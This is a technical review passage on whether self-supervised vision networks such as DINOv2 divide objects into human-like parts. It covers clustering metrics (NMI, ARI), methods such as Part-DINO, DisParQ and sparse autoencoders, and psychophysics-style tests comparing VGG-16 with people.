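The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of patches. Let N be the number of all pairs, A the number that share a part, B the number that share a cluster, and S the number that share both. Random clusters of the same sizes would give S = AB/N on average, so

ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

Both measures equal 1 for a perfect match. ARI is about 0 for random clusters, and NMI is 0 if the clusters reveal nothing.

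Suppose a bird covers twelve patches, four each on the head, wing and tail. A clustering matches these parts except that it groups one wing patch with the head. The twelve patches form N = 66 pairs. Each part contains 6 pairs, so A = 18 pairs share a part. The clusters have five, three and four patches, so B = 10 + 3 + 6 = 19 pairs share a cluster, and S = 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 pairs share both. The value of S expected by chance is 18 × 19/66 = 5.18, so ARI = (15 − 5.18)/(18.5 − 5.18) = 0.74, where 18.5 is the mean of A and B. The entropies are 1.585 bits for the parts, 1.555 for the clusters and 1.855 for the two together. The mutual information is about 1.28 bits, so NMI = 2 × 1.28/3.14 = 0.82.

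If the clustering instead follows every border between parts but splits each part in half, NMI falls only to 0.76, while ARI falls to 0.42. Extra divisions therefore lower both scores even when every border between parts is correct, but they lower ARI much more. Papers usually report both scores multiplied by 100, as does the rest of this section.

The scores also depend on what annotators marked. CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, has up to 15 marked points per bird, such as the beak, crown and tail. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has five per face, at the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Researchers compute NMI and ARI only at the marked points on both datasets, according to *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Dual Representation Alignment* (2024). PartImageNet outlines 41 kinds of part across 11 broad groups,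 such as birds, snakes and aeroplanes, so every pixel of a part can count towards the scores.

### Blurred borders and Part-DINO

Clusters of patches tend to have ragged borders. Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, using 26,459 patches on objects in PartImageNet. They built a reference vector for each annotated part by averaging the DINOv2 features of patches that lay almost entirely inside it. They then measured how similar each patch's feature was to each reference. A feature clearly indicates one part when it is close to that part's reference and far from the others.

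Of these patches, 21.9 per cent contained pixels from more than one part. Features also matched parts less clearly near part borders. The farther a patch was from a border, the larger the gap between its best and second-best match (rank correlation of 0.36), and the less evenly its similarity was spread over the parts (correlation of −0.38 between distance and entropy).

Rawlekar and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of pixels within patches. That is plausible, but transformer patches also take in information from their neighbours, which could blur a feature near a border even if all its pixels come from one part. The correlations are not enough to tell which cause is responsible. A patch that is half head and half body has no single correct label, so an ambiguous feature there is hardly a mistake. The result shows that the grid is too coarse to place a border exactly, but not that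 DINOv2 divides the bird somewhere a person would not.

To fix this, Part-DINO takes the borders between parts from the image itself. It divides the object into about 500 small regions along edges, where brightness changes sharply. It then averages the DINOv2 features within each region and uses these averages to cluster the regions instead of the patches, so a border between parts can run only along the edges.

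On CUB with 16 clusters, this raised NMI from 56.9 to 65.5 and ARI from 35.1 to 46.0. Drawing the regions along changes in DINOv2's own features instead gave an NMI of only 56.4, no better than with plain patches, and an ARI of 39.0. The improvement in NMI therefore came from image edges that the features do not preserve sharply enough. A high score for Part-DINO is evidence that DINOv2 groups regions much as people do, but not that the network itself locates the borders.

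The points marked in CUB test part borders only indirectly. PartImageNet's outlines are a better test, and results on them were mixed. With 50 clusters on the full 158-class version, NMI rose from 32.1 to 41.8 and ARI from 64.7 to 67.0. On a smaller 109-class version, ARI rose from 60.0 to 65.4, but NMI fell from 40.4 to 30.1. Rawlekar and colleagues attribute the fall to NMI's tolerance of many small clusters, as in the example of the bird split into halves, but a drop of ten points is large.

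Edges in an image also don't always match the borders between the parts people see. Part-DINO can miss a border between parts of similar brightness, or treat the edge of a shadow as a border. The border between an animal's head and body often has no visible edge, and PartImageNet's annotators found it hard to place.

### Parts that emerge and parts that are taught

Systems that train further on top of DINOv2 score higher. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a masked part autoencoder, which learns from unlabelled images. It hides 90 per cent of an image's patches, fills the gaps with a small set of learned part vectors, and trains to restore the image. Restoration is easier when each part vector represents a region of similar appearance, so training makes the parts match visible shapes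 more closely.

PDiscoFormer (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) learns from photographs labeled only with the name of the bird or other object. It must divide the object into K parts and predict the name from them, so training favors divisions that help distinguish one species from another.

The table gives NMI followed by ARI. Rawlekar and colleagues report the figures for the first two methods, and Xia and colleagues report those for the other two.

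| Method | Further training | Birds (CUB, K = 16) | Faces (CelebA, K = 16) | Many objects (PartImageNet, 158 classes, K = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clustering | None | 56.9 / 35.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 32.1 / 64.7 |
| Part-DINO | None | 65.5 / 46.0 | 41.0 / 25.2 | 41.8 / 67.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | Species or object names | 73.4 / 55.8 | Not reported | 44.1 / 60.1 |
| Masked part autoencoder | Images only | 79.0 / 66.6 | 70.2 / 60.3 | 55.1 / 73.5 |

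The masked part autoencoder does best without any labels, but its parts come partly from assumptions built into its training target, not from DINOv2 alone. The target includes assumptions such as that a part forms connected areas and has features distinct from those of other parts. When Xia and colleagues removed the term that favours connected areas, ARI on PartImageNet fell from 73.5 to 4.1. PDiscoFormer also assumes that a part stays the same when the image is moved, turned or resized. Without that assumption, its NMI on CUB fell from 73.4 to 56.9, the same as plain clustering. Earlier systems assumed that parts are small and compact, which suits a beak but not a snake's body or an open wing.

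Plain clustering is therefore the best evidence of what self-supervised training produces by itself. The trained systems show that people can get a better division into parts from the same features if they specify what to look for.

High scores on PartImageNet can also be misleading. When Xia and colleagues dropped the term that keeps parts distinct, NMI with eight clusters rose from 33.5 to 55.7, even though the model sometimes outlined only the whole object. The twelve-patch bird suggests how this can happen. If the bird is in front of 24 background patches and the background counts as one more region, a method that separates bird from background but finds no parts scores 78 on NMI and 85 on ARI. Sorting whole objects into birds and snakes can raise the scores too, because it narrows down which parts a pixel could belong to.

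Image encoders trained on outlines or text can produce worse part features than DINOv2. When Xia and colleagues replaced DINOv2 in their system with the encoder of Segment Anything (SAM), a model trained to outline whatever a user indicates, NMI on PartImageNet fell from 55.1 to 17.2. With the encoder of CLIP, which learned from captions, it was 33.2. They attribute the lower scores to SAM's training concentrating on boundaries and CLIP's on matching a description to the whole image. The comparison measures only how well the encoders' features sort into parts, so SAM might still outline a wing accurately when a user clicks on it, even if its features do not mark it as the same kind of thing as a wing in another photograph.

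### Why faces fail

The near-zero score on faces is surprising, because people know the parts of a face better than those of most objects. Plain clustering scored an NMI of at most 3.3 on CelebA with 4, 8 or 16 clusters. Yet when Amir and colleagues used clusters from the same method to predict the positions of the facial landmarks, the predictions were better than those of nearly all earlier methods.

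Rawlekar and colleagues report the collapse without explaining it. One likely reason is that the five marked points all lie near the eyes, nose and mouth, as Xia and colleagues point out. If the clusters separate hair, forehead, neck and the middle of the face, all five points fall in the same cluster, and NMI is zero even if the division is sensible. The positions of hair and neck would still help to predict where the eyes are, which would explain the good landmark results. The clusters might instead sort faces by something unrelated to parts, such as lighting. The landmark results don't rule this out, since even crude information about where the face is would help to predict landmarks.

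The features contain the information needed to separate the points. Part-DINO reaches 41.0 with frozen DINOv2 features and added edges, and the masked part autoencoder reaches 70.2 with the same frozen network. Plain clustering fails because the differences between eye, nose and mouth are too small, compared with other differences in the pool of patches, to produce separate clusters.

The benchmark can also penalise a division that most people would find natural. Under one training setting, the masked part autoencoder treated sunglasses and hands as separate parts instead of dividing up the face, and its NMI dropped from 59.6 to 25.5.

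### The number of clusters

All these methods require someone to choose K, and that choice determines which parts appear. With four parts on CUB, PDiscoFormer put a bird's beak and legs in the same part. With 16, it separated them and distinguished several areas of the wing. On flowers, two parts cleanly separated the petals from the green base, and larger numbers tended to split these areas further. On PartImageNet, by contrast, the number of parts used for each broad group of objects hardly changed as K grew from 8 to 50.

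The number of clusters, K, also limits the score. Plain clustering on CUB rose from an NMI of 39.8 with four clusters to 54.0 with eight and 56.9 with sixteen. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because four clusters cannot separate 15 points. If all 15 marked points were equally common, the best division into four clusters would score about 68. The usual choice of K is 16, so researchers already give the method roughly the number of points that people marked.

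People also divide objects at several levels. A feather is part of a wing, and a wing is part of a bird. Coarse and fine clusterings could therefore both match human parts, at different levels, but k-means puts each patch in exactly one group. Other methods let a patch belong to more than one group or learn the concepts directly. These include sparse autoencoders and *DisParQ* (2026), which learns part concepts without labels.

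### Left and right

A dog's left and right front paws are the same kind of part but different parts of the dog. To match a paw in one photograph to the same paw in another, a system needs to recognise paws and also work out which way the dog is facing. *Telling Left from Right* (2023) treats this as a separate problem, harder than matching kinds of part.

Clusters usually don't separate left parts from right ones. *Learning Universal Semantic Correspondences with No Supervision and Automatic Data* (Shtedritski, 2023) shows that DINO-type features group the legs of all the animals together. The benchmarks hardly penalise this. According to *PARTICLE* (2023), CUB's 15 points reduce to 12 if left and right are merged. A clustering whose only error was merging these pairs would still score about 95 on NMI and 82 on ARI if all the points were equally common.

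Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, measured the confusion directly, using 28,978 marked points from a benchmark of paired photographs. Each test compared the feature at a point in one photograph with the features at its true match and the match's mirror-image counterpart in the other. The true match was closer in 58.6 per cent of tests for DINOv2 and 64.9 per cent for its successor, DINOv3. CLIP scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

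Even this small advantage seems to come partly from position in the image. Objects in paired photographs often face the same way, so a left paw tends to appear on the same side in both. A rule that picks the candidate on the same side of the object was right 67.1 per cent of the time, more often than either network. When this rule was wrong, DINOv2 was right only 33.6 per cent of the time and DINOv3 36.1 per cent, both well below chance. Left-right swaps made up 32 per cent of DINOv2's matching errors.

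Networks that generate images also have trouble with mirrored parts, according to *Diffusion Trajectory Modeling for Semantic Correspondence* (2026). Training can largely overcome this problem. In *Teaching DINOv3 About Partial 3D Geometry* (2026), features trained to reflect three-dimensional shape distinguished left from right with 91.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.4 per cent for combined DINOv2 and image-generator features.

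Wang also examined where such an improvement arises in MARCO, a matching system that adds trained layers to DINOv2. In the difficult cases where position points to the wrong part, the features indicated the correct part 36.1 per cent of the time before MARCO's last trained stage and 84.6 per cent after it. That stage also produces a finer grid, but accuracy was still 84.4 per cent when Wang averaged the output back to the original grid, so the finer resolution does not explain the improvement. The last stage's only input is the earlier features, so they must already have contained the information about left and right. Clustering can use only the similarities between features, and those did not reflect this information.

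## Dictionaries of concepts learned from network features

Searching for concepts in single units or clusters of patches limits what can be found. A patch on the ear of a brown rabbit shows an ear, fur, a brown surface and perhaps the edge of the animal. K-means clustering puts each patch in only one group, so it can group this patch by body part or by texture, but not both. Several units can respond to the same patch, but a layer has only one unit for each number in its features (768 in the base-sized DINOv2), and many units respond to several unrelated things.

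A network could represent far more than 768 concepts with 768 numbers. Only 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. If a patch involves only a few concepts at a time, the slight overlaps between their directions cause little interference. The linear representation hypothesis holds that every patch feature is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and that each direction stands for one concept. If that is right, researchers can recover the network's own set of concepts and see how many are object parts.

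### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns such a vocabulary from the features alone. It is a small network that takes in a patch feature x and produces a copy of it, x̂, by way of a long list of numbers z, most of which are zero:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder W_enc has one row for each dictionary entry, and the row measures how strongly that entry is present in the patch. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction that belongs to one entry, and z gives the amount of each direction to add up. The vector b is a constant that the encoder subtracts and the decoder puts back. Training runs through a large number of patches and adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the loss

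L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises a long description, and λ sets the balance between them. Many recent versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest values in z.

Suppose features had only three numbers, b was zero, and the dictionary had four entries: "wheel" (1, 0, 0), "black" (0, 1, 0), "grass" (0, 0, 1) and "spokes" (0.6, 0.8, 0). A patch on a bicycle wheel has the feature (2.6, 0.8, 0.1). Adding 2 times "wheel" and 1 times "spokes" gives (2.6, 0.8, 0), which differs from the patch's feature by 0.1 in the last number, so the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.31.

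The same patch can also be described as 2.6 of "wheel" and 0.8 of "black", which gives exactly the same copy and a loss of 0.01 + 0.1 × 3.4 = 0.35. The penalty on length narrowly favours the description that uses "spokes", but in a version that keeps only the two largest values, the two descriptions tie. Neither loss refers to parts. People name the entries afterwards by looking at the patches where each one is active.

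### What the dictionaries contain

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2 from 1.4 million photographs. The dictionary describes each image patch with eight entries, and these descriptions account for more than 88 per cent of the variation in DINOv2's features. The researchers then calculated how much each entry contributed to linear readouts that use those features to name objects, outline them or estimate depth.

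Objects and their parts are among the most important entries for naming things. But for several kinds of animal, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three entries is active everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" entries. They stop being active when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. No everyday word covers them, and the nearest description would be "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". They are also a reason to distrust labels based on the images that activate an entry most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes that such labels work only for entries tied to a particular place.

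The 50 most important entries for outlining objects all follow contours, such as the edges of ears, towers and the spines of sea urchins. Depth estimates draw on entries for perspective lines, shadows and changes between fine and coarse texture. Three entries are active throughout the image collection and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Hundreds more are active only on the registers, extra vectors that DINOv2 processes alongside the patches and that have no location in the image. These entries reflect lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. A photographer would recognise many of these properties, but they are not object parts.

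*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides the largest manual annotation, covering 6,600 dictionary entries from every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a transformer trained with labels. In the early layers of the label-trained network, entries respond to small patterns. One detects L-shaped corners but misses them when the patch grid splits them. A deeper entry responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Entries in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and some responded to the gap between two objects or to a vanishing point.

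The annotation gives no figure for parts alone, because its "object" category includes any concrete thing the annotators could identify. The definition's examples are the sky, the ground, a dog and a dog's nose. (A separate category, for everything in the picture except the main object, would suit the "Elsewhere" entries.) The evidence therefore shows that part entries exist, but not how common they are.

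Even a clear label can mislead, because an entry labelled "dog" might respond to a bit of fur or to the whole animal. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes these cases in CLIP. The test compares two crops of one photograph, offset by a single patch, so that most patches contain identical pixels in both crops but have slightly different surroundings. An entry that responds to fur should activate on the same fur in both crops, while one that summarises the wider image may activate somewhere else. Most of CLIP's entries stayed in the same place, but a distinct minority moved considerably. An entry in that minority could be labelled "paw" and still not show where the paw is.

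People also see parts within parts, which a flat list of entries cannot express. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this structure in *CFM*. A CFM, or concept foundation model, uses a single dictionary for naming, outlining and captioning. The one for CLIP has 8,192 entries. During training, the first few entries must reproduce each feature as well as they can by themselves, and progressively larger sets then add detail, so the early entries tend to be general and the later ones specific. The researchers then looked for pairs in which one entry is almost always active on the patches where the other is. For example, "turtle" is active wherever "turtle shell" is, so "turtle" is the parent.

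By the same rule, "turtle" is also the parent of "leatherback turtle". A shell is a part of a turtle and a leatherback is a kind of turtle, but the rule treats the two links alike. The hierarchy therefore includes part-whole links but doesn't mark which ones they are. In a survey of about 1,000 entries with five raters each, people judged more than half mostly or completely consistent. A consistent entry picks out the same thing each time, whether or not that thing is a part.

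### One concept for each patch

Because the entries of a sparse autoencoder overlap, they do not divide an object into separate regions. *DisParQ* changes this by assigning every location to exactly one concept. It works in five steps:

1. A frozen DINOv2 turns the image into a 16-by-16 grid of features. DisParQ combines the features from the last four layers and enlarges the grid to 32 by 32, using the original image as a guide.
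2. It compares each location with 1,024 learned reference vectors, one per concept, and selects the 16 concepts that best suit the image as a whole.
3. It assigns each location to the nearest of these 16.
4. For each region that results, it records how the region's average feature differs from the reference vector. This record, called an attribute, is a code of 16 symbols with 64 possible values each. It allows one "wheel" concept to cover wheels of different types.
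5. A decoder receives only the map of concepts and the attributes, and must reproduce the vector with which DINOv2 summarises the whole image.

Training uses no labels, captions or part outlines. The table compares the result with the best score among three sparse autoencoders on the same DINOv2 features. All figures are percentages or scores multiplied by 100.

| Measure | DisParQ | Best sparse autoencoder |
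|---|---|---|
| NMI with annotated parts (PartImageNet) | 69.8 | 60.1 |
| ARI with annotated parts (PartImageNet) | 62.3 | 36.0 |
| Locality: does a concept cover one part? (PartImageNet) | 36.4 | 24.7 |
| Consistency: is it the same part in every image? (PartImageNet) | 16.3 | 9.8 |
| Purity of concepts at marked points (CUB) | 54.5 | 15.1 |
| Same part retrieved first (PartImageNet) | 79.7 | 58.3 |

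The NMI and ARI figures are not comparable with those for clustering above, because the researchers first matched each concept to the part it most often covers. Splitting a wing into several concepts therefore does not lower a method's score. Both measures also favor methods that give each location a single label, which sparse autoencoders are not designed to do. ProtoQuant, an earlier method that comes close to one label per patch, scored 68.7 on NMI and 56.3 on ARI without using class labels. Much of DisParQ's lead over sparse autoencoders on these two measures may therefore come from using a single label rather than from better concepts.

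The other measures also depend on the set-up. Wittenmayer and colleagues report a locality of 44.3 for CFM on PartImageNet. In DisParQ's comparison, which kept only the 16 strongest concepts in each image, the released version of CFM scored 22.9.

The retrieval test measures more directly whether a concept stands for a part. The researchers took an annotated region, such as a fox's head, and listed how much of it each concept covered. They then ranked the annotated regions in all the other images by how closely their lists matched this one. With DisParQ, the top-ranked region showed the same part 79.7 per cent of the time. A control based only on which part labels tend to occur together scored 43.9 per cent, so DisParQ's concepts capture more than the type of animal.

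But the top-ranked region can come from another photograph of a fox. Mean average precision also depends on how highly all the other examples of the part rank, including those from different species, and DisParQ scored only 30.5 on this measure. PDiscoFormer, which learns from class names, scored up to 45.9 with 50 parts, although its top match was right less often and it was tested on slightly different regions. DisParQ probably scored lower because its dictionary of 1,024 concepts spreads "head" over several entries, so the heads of distant species share few entries.

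People could recognise the concepts in new images, though not perfectly. In one study, 120 participants each saw examples of a concept and then chose which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were right 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for an earlier method called PIP-Net and 53 per cent for CFM, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even DisParQ's error rate of 31 per cent is high for concepts that are supposed to match familiar parts.

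A linear probe on DisParQ's output named the object in ImageNet photographs correctly 83.2 per cent of the time, against 83.4 per cent for a probe on DINOv2 itself. Accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points without the attributes, so a list of parts alone leaves out some of what DINOv2 encodes about an object. Naming 16 concepts out of 1,024 takes 160 bits, while the attributes can hold 1,536 bits. For a beak, they describe its appearance, some of which varies directly with the species. DINOv2's patch features also include information from their surroundings, so the code for a beak can carry information about the rest of the bird.

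### Finding parts or creating them

DisParQ's regions look more like parts than those of a sparse autoencoder, but its training encourages this. One term in its loss penalises assigning neighbouring locations to different concepts. Others reward confident assignments, distinct regions, and concepts that move with the image when it is shifted, turned or resized. CFM also smooths its features before it learns any concepts, by averaging each patch's CLIP feature with those of patches that have similar DINO features. Such assumptions can make a large difference, as they did for the masked part autoencoder.

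DisParQ's penalty is gentler where features change abruptly, which should let borders settle where DINOv2 itself registers a difference. For two neighbours whose features are a squared distance d² apart, the penalty has the weight

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the value that 90 per cent of neighbouring pairs do not exceed. At d² = σ² the weight is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. For nine pairs in ten, then, the pull towards a shared concept keeps at least 61 per cent of its full strength, and some of those pairs probably straddle a border between parts. The penalty leaves the features a say in where the borders run, but it is still a substantial push towards large, smooth regions.

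Smoothness can produce a neat head-shaped region in one photograph, but it does not explain why the same concept appears on heads in other photographs. Retrieval is therefore better evidence than neat borders. A plain sparse autoencoder is a useful comparison because its loss treats every patch separately and does not reward compact regions. The best of three retrieved the right part first 58.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for the control. The other two did so 48.6 and 41.4 per cent of the time. Some of the division into parts is evidently present in DINOv2's features, but how much a dictionary recovers depends heavily on the method.

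### Checking the entries against people's concepts

Most evidence that dictionary entries are meaningful comes from showing people a few strong examples, which was already a weak test for single units. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) instead compares entries with labels that people had already given to whole collections of images. For birds, it uses CUB's 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of the belly, breast and wings. For everyday scenes, it uses the names of the objects present.

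They recorded whether each entry was active at all for each image, and measured the match with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose 60 birds have striped bellies and an entry is active for 50 birds, 30 of them striped. Its precision is 0.6, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.55. If a second entry is active for 25 other birds, 20 of them striped, counting a bird when either entry is active raises precision to 0.67, recall to 0.83 and F1 to 0.74. Small groups of entries scored consistently higher than single entries, as one would expect if a dictionary often splits one human concept into several entries.

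Even with groups of up to three entries, dictionaries for CLIP matched the annotations far less well than linear probes trained on the same features. The features therefore contain distinctions that people make but that the dictionaries do not represent as separate entries. Because the test uses whole images, it provides little evidence about where parts are located. Nearly every bird has a belly, so "belly" by itself would be a useless label for a whole image. The test instead measures whether dictionaries capture the properties of parts.

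An entry can also match an attribute just because the attribute often appears alongside something else. If most birds with striped bellies live near water, an entry for water will match "striped belly" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the same bird, pose and background. The entries matched to "spotted" should then switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to these edits. With one common type of sparse autoencoder, small dictionaries responded best to the bird edits and responses worsened sharply as size increased, while matches kept improving up to 2,048 entries. The largest dictionary in the study had 4,096 entries, an eighth of the number that Fel and colleagues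 used for DINOv2. Their dictionary describes patches from a much more varied collection of images, so its best size may well be different.

Klotz and colleagues also ran established measures of interpretability on an autoencoder with random, untrained weights. It scored nearly the same as trained autoencoders on how similar an entry's top images are to each other, and higher than them on whether images that are neighbours in the original features stay neighbours.

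Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether such measures agree with one another. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on features from three networks and three image collections, giving 27 combinations. Alongside the standard measures, they used one that imitates a person explaining an entry. A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid laid over the image. A language model receives the captions for five images in which the entry is highly active, along with the entry's activation in each square, and guesses the concept. It then predicts the activations in new images from their captions and its guess. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

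Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, two of them in the unexpected direction. None of the standard measures correlated strongly with the explanation score. All 27 autoencoders accounted for at least 89 per cent of the variation in their features, but the highest average explanation score was 0.43. Reproducing features accurately evidently does not show that people can understand the dictionary entries used to do it.

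The explanation score rests on little evidence. Chiaburu and colleagues checked it against 16 people, and the people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62. But that figure comes from 14 images and two entries, "branches" and "water", and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The score is also poorly suited to judging entries for parts. Each square is 56 pixels wide, so a beak shares its caption with much of the head, and the captioning model is instructed to describe textures, shapes and colours. An entry that follows beaks perfectly could score low because no caption mentions a beak.

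One of the unexpected correlations is a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, which predicts descriptions with few entries and directions nearly at right angles. The autoencoders that used fewer entries per patch had directions that were more alike. Fel and colleagues also found that their DINOv2 directions overlapped more than random ones would, and that some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in opposite directions. They suggest that a patch feature instead combines positions among typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around an example rather than a direction that extends indefinitely. If that is right, a single dictionary entry cannot express the limits of "ear" in the network's features, however well it is trained.

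### Would a second dictionary have the same entries?

The bicycle patch above had two descriptions that reproduced its feature equally well. Training on many patches narrows the choice, because each entry has to be useful in many places, but more than one solution may remain. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights might produce different entries, such as "spokes" in one and "black" in the other. Fel and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary sparse autoencoders produce inconsistent entries from run to run. An entry that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the network, since it could be a product of that run.

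To fix this, they require every entry to be a weighted average of real patch features, which they approximate with 128,000 cluster centres. This makes the dictionary more reproducible and prevents entries from pointing in directions that no patch takes. But it adds another assumption about what concepts are like. Repeated runs could then agree because the same assumption constrains them, even if the network itself divides objects differently.

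A direct test would train several dictionaries on the same features and count the entries that have a counterpart in the others. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, use similar matching for a different purpose. They train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer at many points during a transformer's training, and pair entries that rank the images similarly. They find that the layer where an entry is easiest to detect shifts mostly early in training, more often towards earlier layers, and that deep layers settle first. Because both the network and the autoencoder change between checkpoints, a missing counterpart could mean that the network lost the concept or only that the second autoencoder didn't learn it.

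The average match between CFM's dictionary entries and human parts hardly depends on the number of entries. When Wittenmayer and colleagues trained CFM with about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 entries, locality on PartImageNet was 43.9, 44.3 and 44.6, and consistency was 15.8, 15.3 and 15.7. These averages could stay the same even if the individual entries changed, for example if one dictionary had a single entry for the wheel and another had separate entries for the tyre, rim and spokes.

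## Objects cut at natural and unnatural places

Results from clusters and dictionaries depend on researchers' choices, such as the number of clusters or the penalties in the training loss. A test with broken objects doesn't require these choices. It uses three pictures: an object in one piece, the same object broken at a natural cut, and the object broken somewhere else. A viewer that already divides the object into its natural parts should find the natural break the smaller change. Researchers can give the same test to people and networks, so it allows the most direct comparison.

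### What search times reveal about parts

In a visual search task, people look for one odd item among many identical ones. The more the odd item resembles the others, the longer they take to find it. Xu and Singh (2002) made the odd item a broken object and the others intact copies of it. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) summarises the result: the broken object was much harder to find when it was cut at a natural place than at an unnatural one. So the naturally cut object looks more like the whole to people.

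The likely reason is that human vision already represents the object as parts. If it represents a mug as a body and a handle, pulling off the handle leaves both parts intact and changes only the space between them. A break through the middle of the body leaves two pieces that match neither part. The task never mentions parts, so its result depends less on names and instructions than the results of experiments in which people drew cuts on outlines.

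Search times can also measure how different two images look to people. *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* (Arun, 2022) takes one divided by the search time as this perceived difference. This assumes that people gather evidence that an item is different until they have enough to respond. If the evidence arrives twice as fast, they need half the time, so the reciprocal of the time measures the strength of the difference. Arun adds that these values meet the mathematical conditions for a distance. When an experiment varies the number of items on the screen, researchers can instead use the search slope, which is the increase in search time per additional item.

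### The part processing index

Jacob and colleagues gave the three pictures to VGG-16, the convolutional network trained to name objects, and recorded the activations of every layer. The activations of one layer form a long vector. The distance between two pictures is the Euclidean distance between their vectors, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Let dₙ be the distance between the intact object and the version broken at a natural cut, and dᵤ the distance between the intact object and the version broken at an unnatural cut. The part processing index is

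(dᵤ − dₙ) / (dᵤ + dₙ).

The index is positive if the natural cut changes the object less than the unnatural cut, as it does for people, and negative if it changes the object more. Dividing by the sum removes the units, so the index ranges from −1 to 1 for both search times and activations.

Suppose each extra item on the screen costs people 50 milliseconds when the target has a natural cut and 30 when it has an unnatural one. Then dₙ is 1/50, or 0.020, and dᵤ is 1/30, or 0.033, so the index is 0.25. If the distances in one layer of a network were 12 for the natural cut and 8 for the unnatural cut, the index would be (8 − 12)/(8 + 12) = −0.2. That layer would treat the natural cut as the bigger change. (All these numbers are made up.)

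In VGG-16, the index became positive in the middle layers. It then turned negative, the opposite of the human pattern, from about the fourth or fifth of the network's five convolutional blocks onwards. An untrained copy of the network with random weights showed no such fall, which suggests that learning to name objects caused it.

Jacob and colleagues counted a property as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer, because the network bases its answer on that layer. By this rule, VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two versions of ResNet, a family of deeper convolutional networks, all lacked the property. The results were similar for a second VGG-16 trained from different starting weights and for other measures of distance.

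Whether VGG-16 passes depends on the choice of layer, since it would pass if the middle layers counted. Jacob and colleagues have no firm explanation for effects that appear in the middle layers and then vanish, but suggest that they may be intermediate steps towards the final answer. That is plausible for parts. A network could use a handle to recognise a mug and then discard the information about where the handle ends, because the right answer is "mug" wherever the object is cut.

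### Predicting whole objects from their parts

Breaking an object also creates a gap and new edges, and a network may respond to these instead of to the division into parts. A second experiment avoids this problem by using whole shapes that can be divided in two ways, for example into a top and a bottom or into left and right halves. If a person or network represents the shapes by one of these divisions, differences between the parts in that division should predict differences between whole shapes better than differences between the parts in the other division do.

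Jacob and colleagues started from seven shapes. They recombined the natural parts of these shapes in every possible way to make a set of 49 objects, and did the same with the unnatural parts. The seven original shapes belong to both sets. For an object made of parts A and B and another made of parts C and D, the part-sum model predicts the distance as

d(AB, CD) = k + S_AC + S_BD + X_AD + X_BC + W_AB + W_CD.

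The S terms stand for differences between parts in the same position, such as the two tops. The X terms compare parts in opposite positions, such as the top of one object and the bottom of the other. The W terms describe the relation between the two parts of each object, and k is a constant.

The model's terms can be estimated because each one occurs in many pairs of objects. The term S_AC, for instance, contributes to the distance between AB and CD and to the distance between AB and CE. Seven parts form 21 different pairs, so the three kinds of term and the constant give 3 × 21 + 1 = 64 unknown values. A set of 49 objects has 1,176 pairs. Jacob and colleagues used 492 pairs from each set, far more than the number of unknowns, and found the best-fitting values by linear regression.

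They then took only the 21 pairs formed by the seven original shapes and calculated the correlation between the actual distances and the distances each model predicted. The natural part advantage is the correlation for the model with natural parts minus the correlation for the model with unnatural parts. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 would give an advantage of 0.2.

Comparing two divisions is essential because a good fit alone does not show that a viewer sees parts. Arun reports that part sums also predict how different two shapes look to people when the shapes don't seem to have any parts. But when he and Pramod tested shapes that could be divided into either top and bottom parts or left and right parts, the top-and-bottom model explained people's search times better. People evidently favoured that division even though the shapes were shown whole.

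VGG-16 showed little or no natural part advantage in most layers. A temporary advantage appeared in some later layers, but training cannot explain it, because the untrained network showed a similar trend. The two experiments also gave conflicting evidence about where in the network parts might appear. The index for broken objects was positive in the middle layers and negative afterwards, while the advantage in the part-sum test appeared only late. If one layer of VGG-16 divided objects as people do, both effects should have appeared in that layer. Jacob and colleagues concluded that the network does not systematically divide objects into parts, with or without training.

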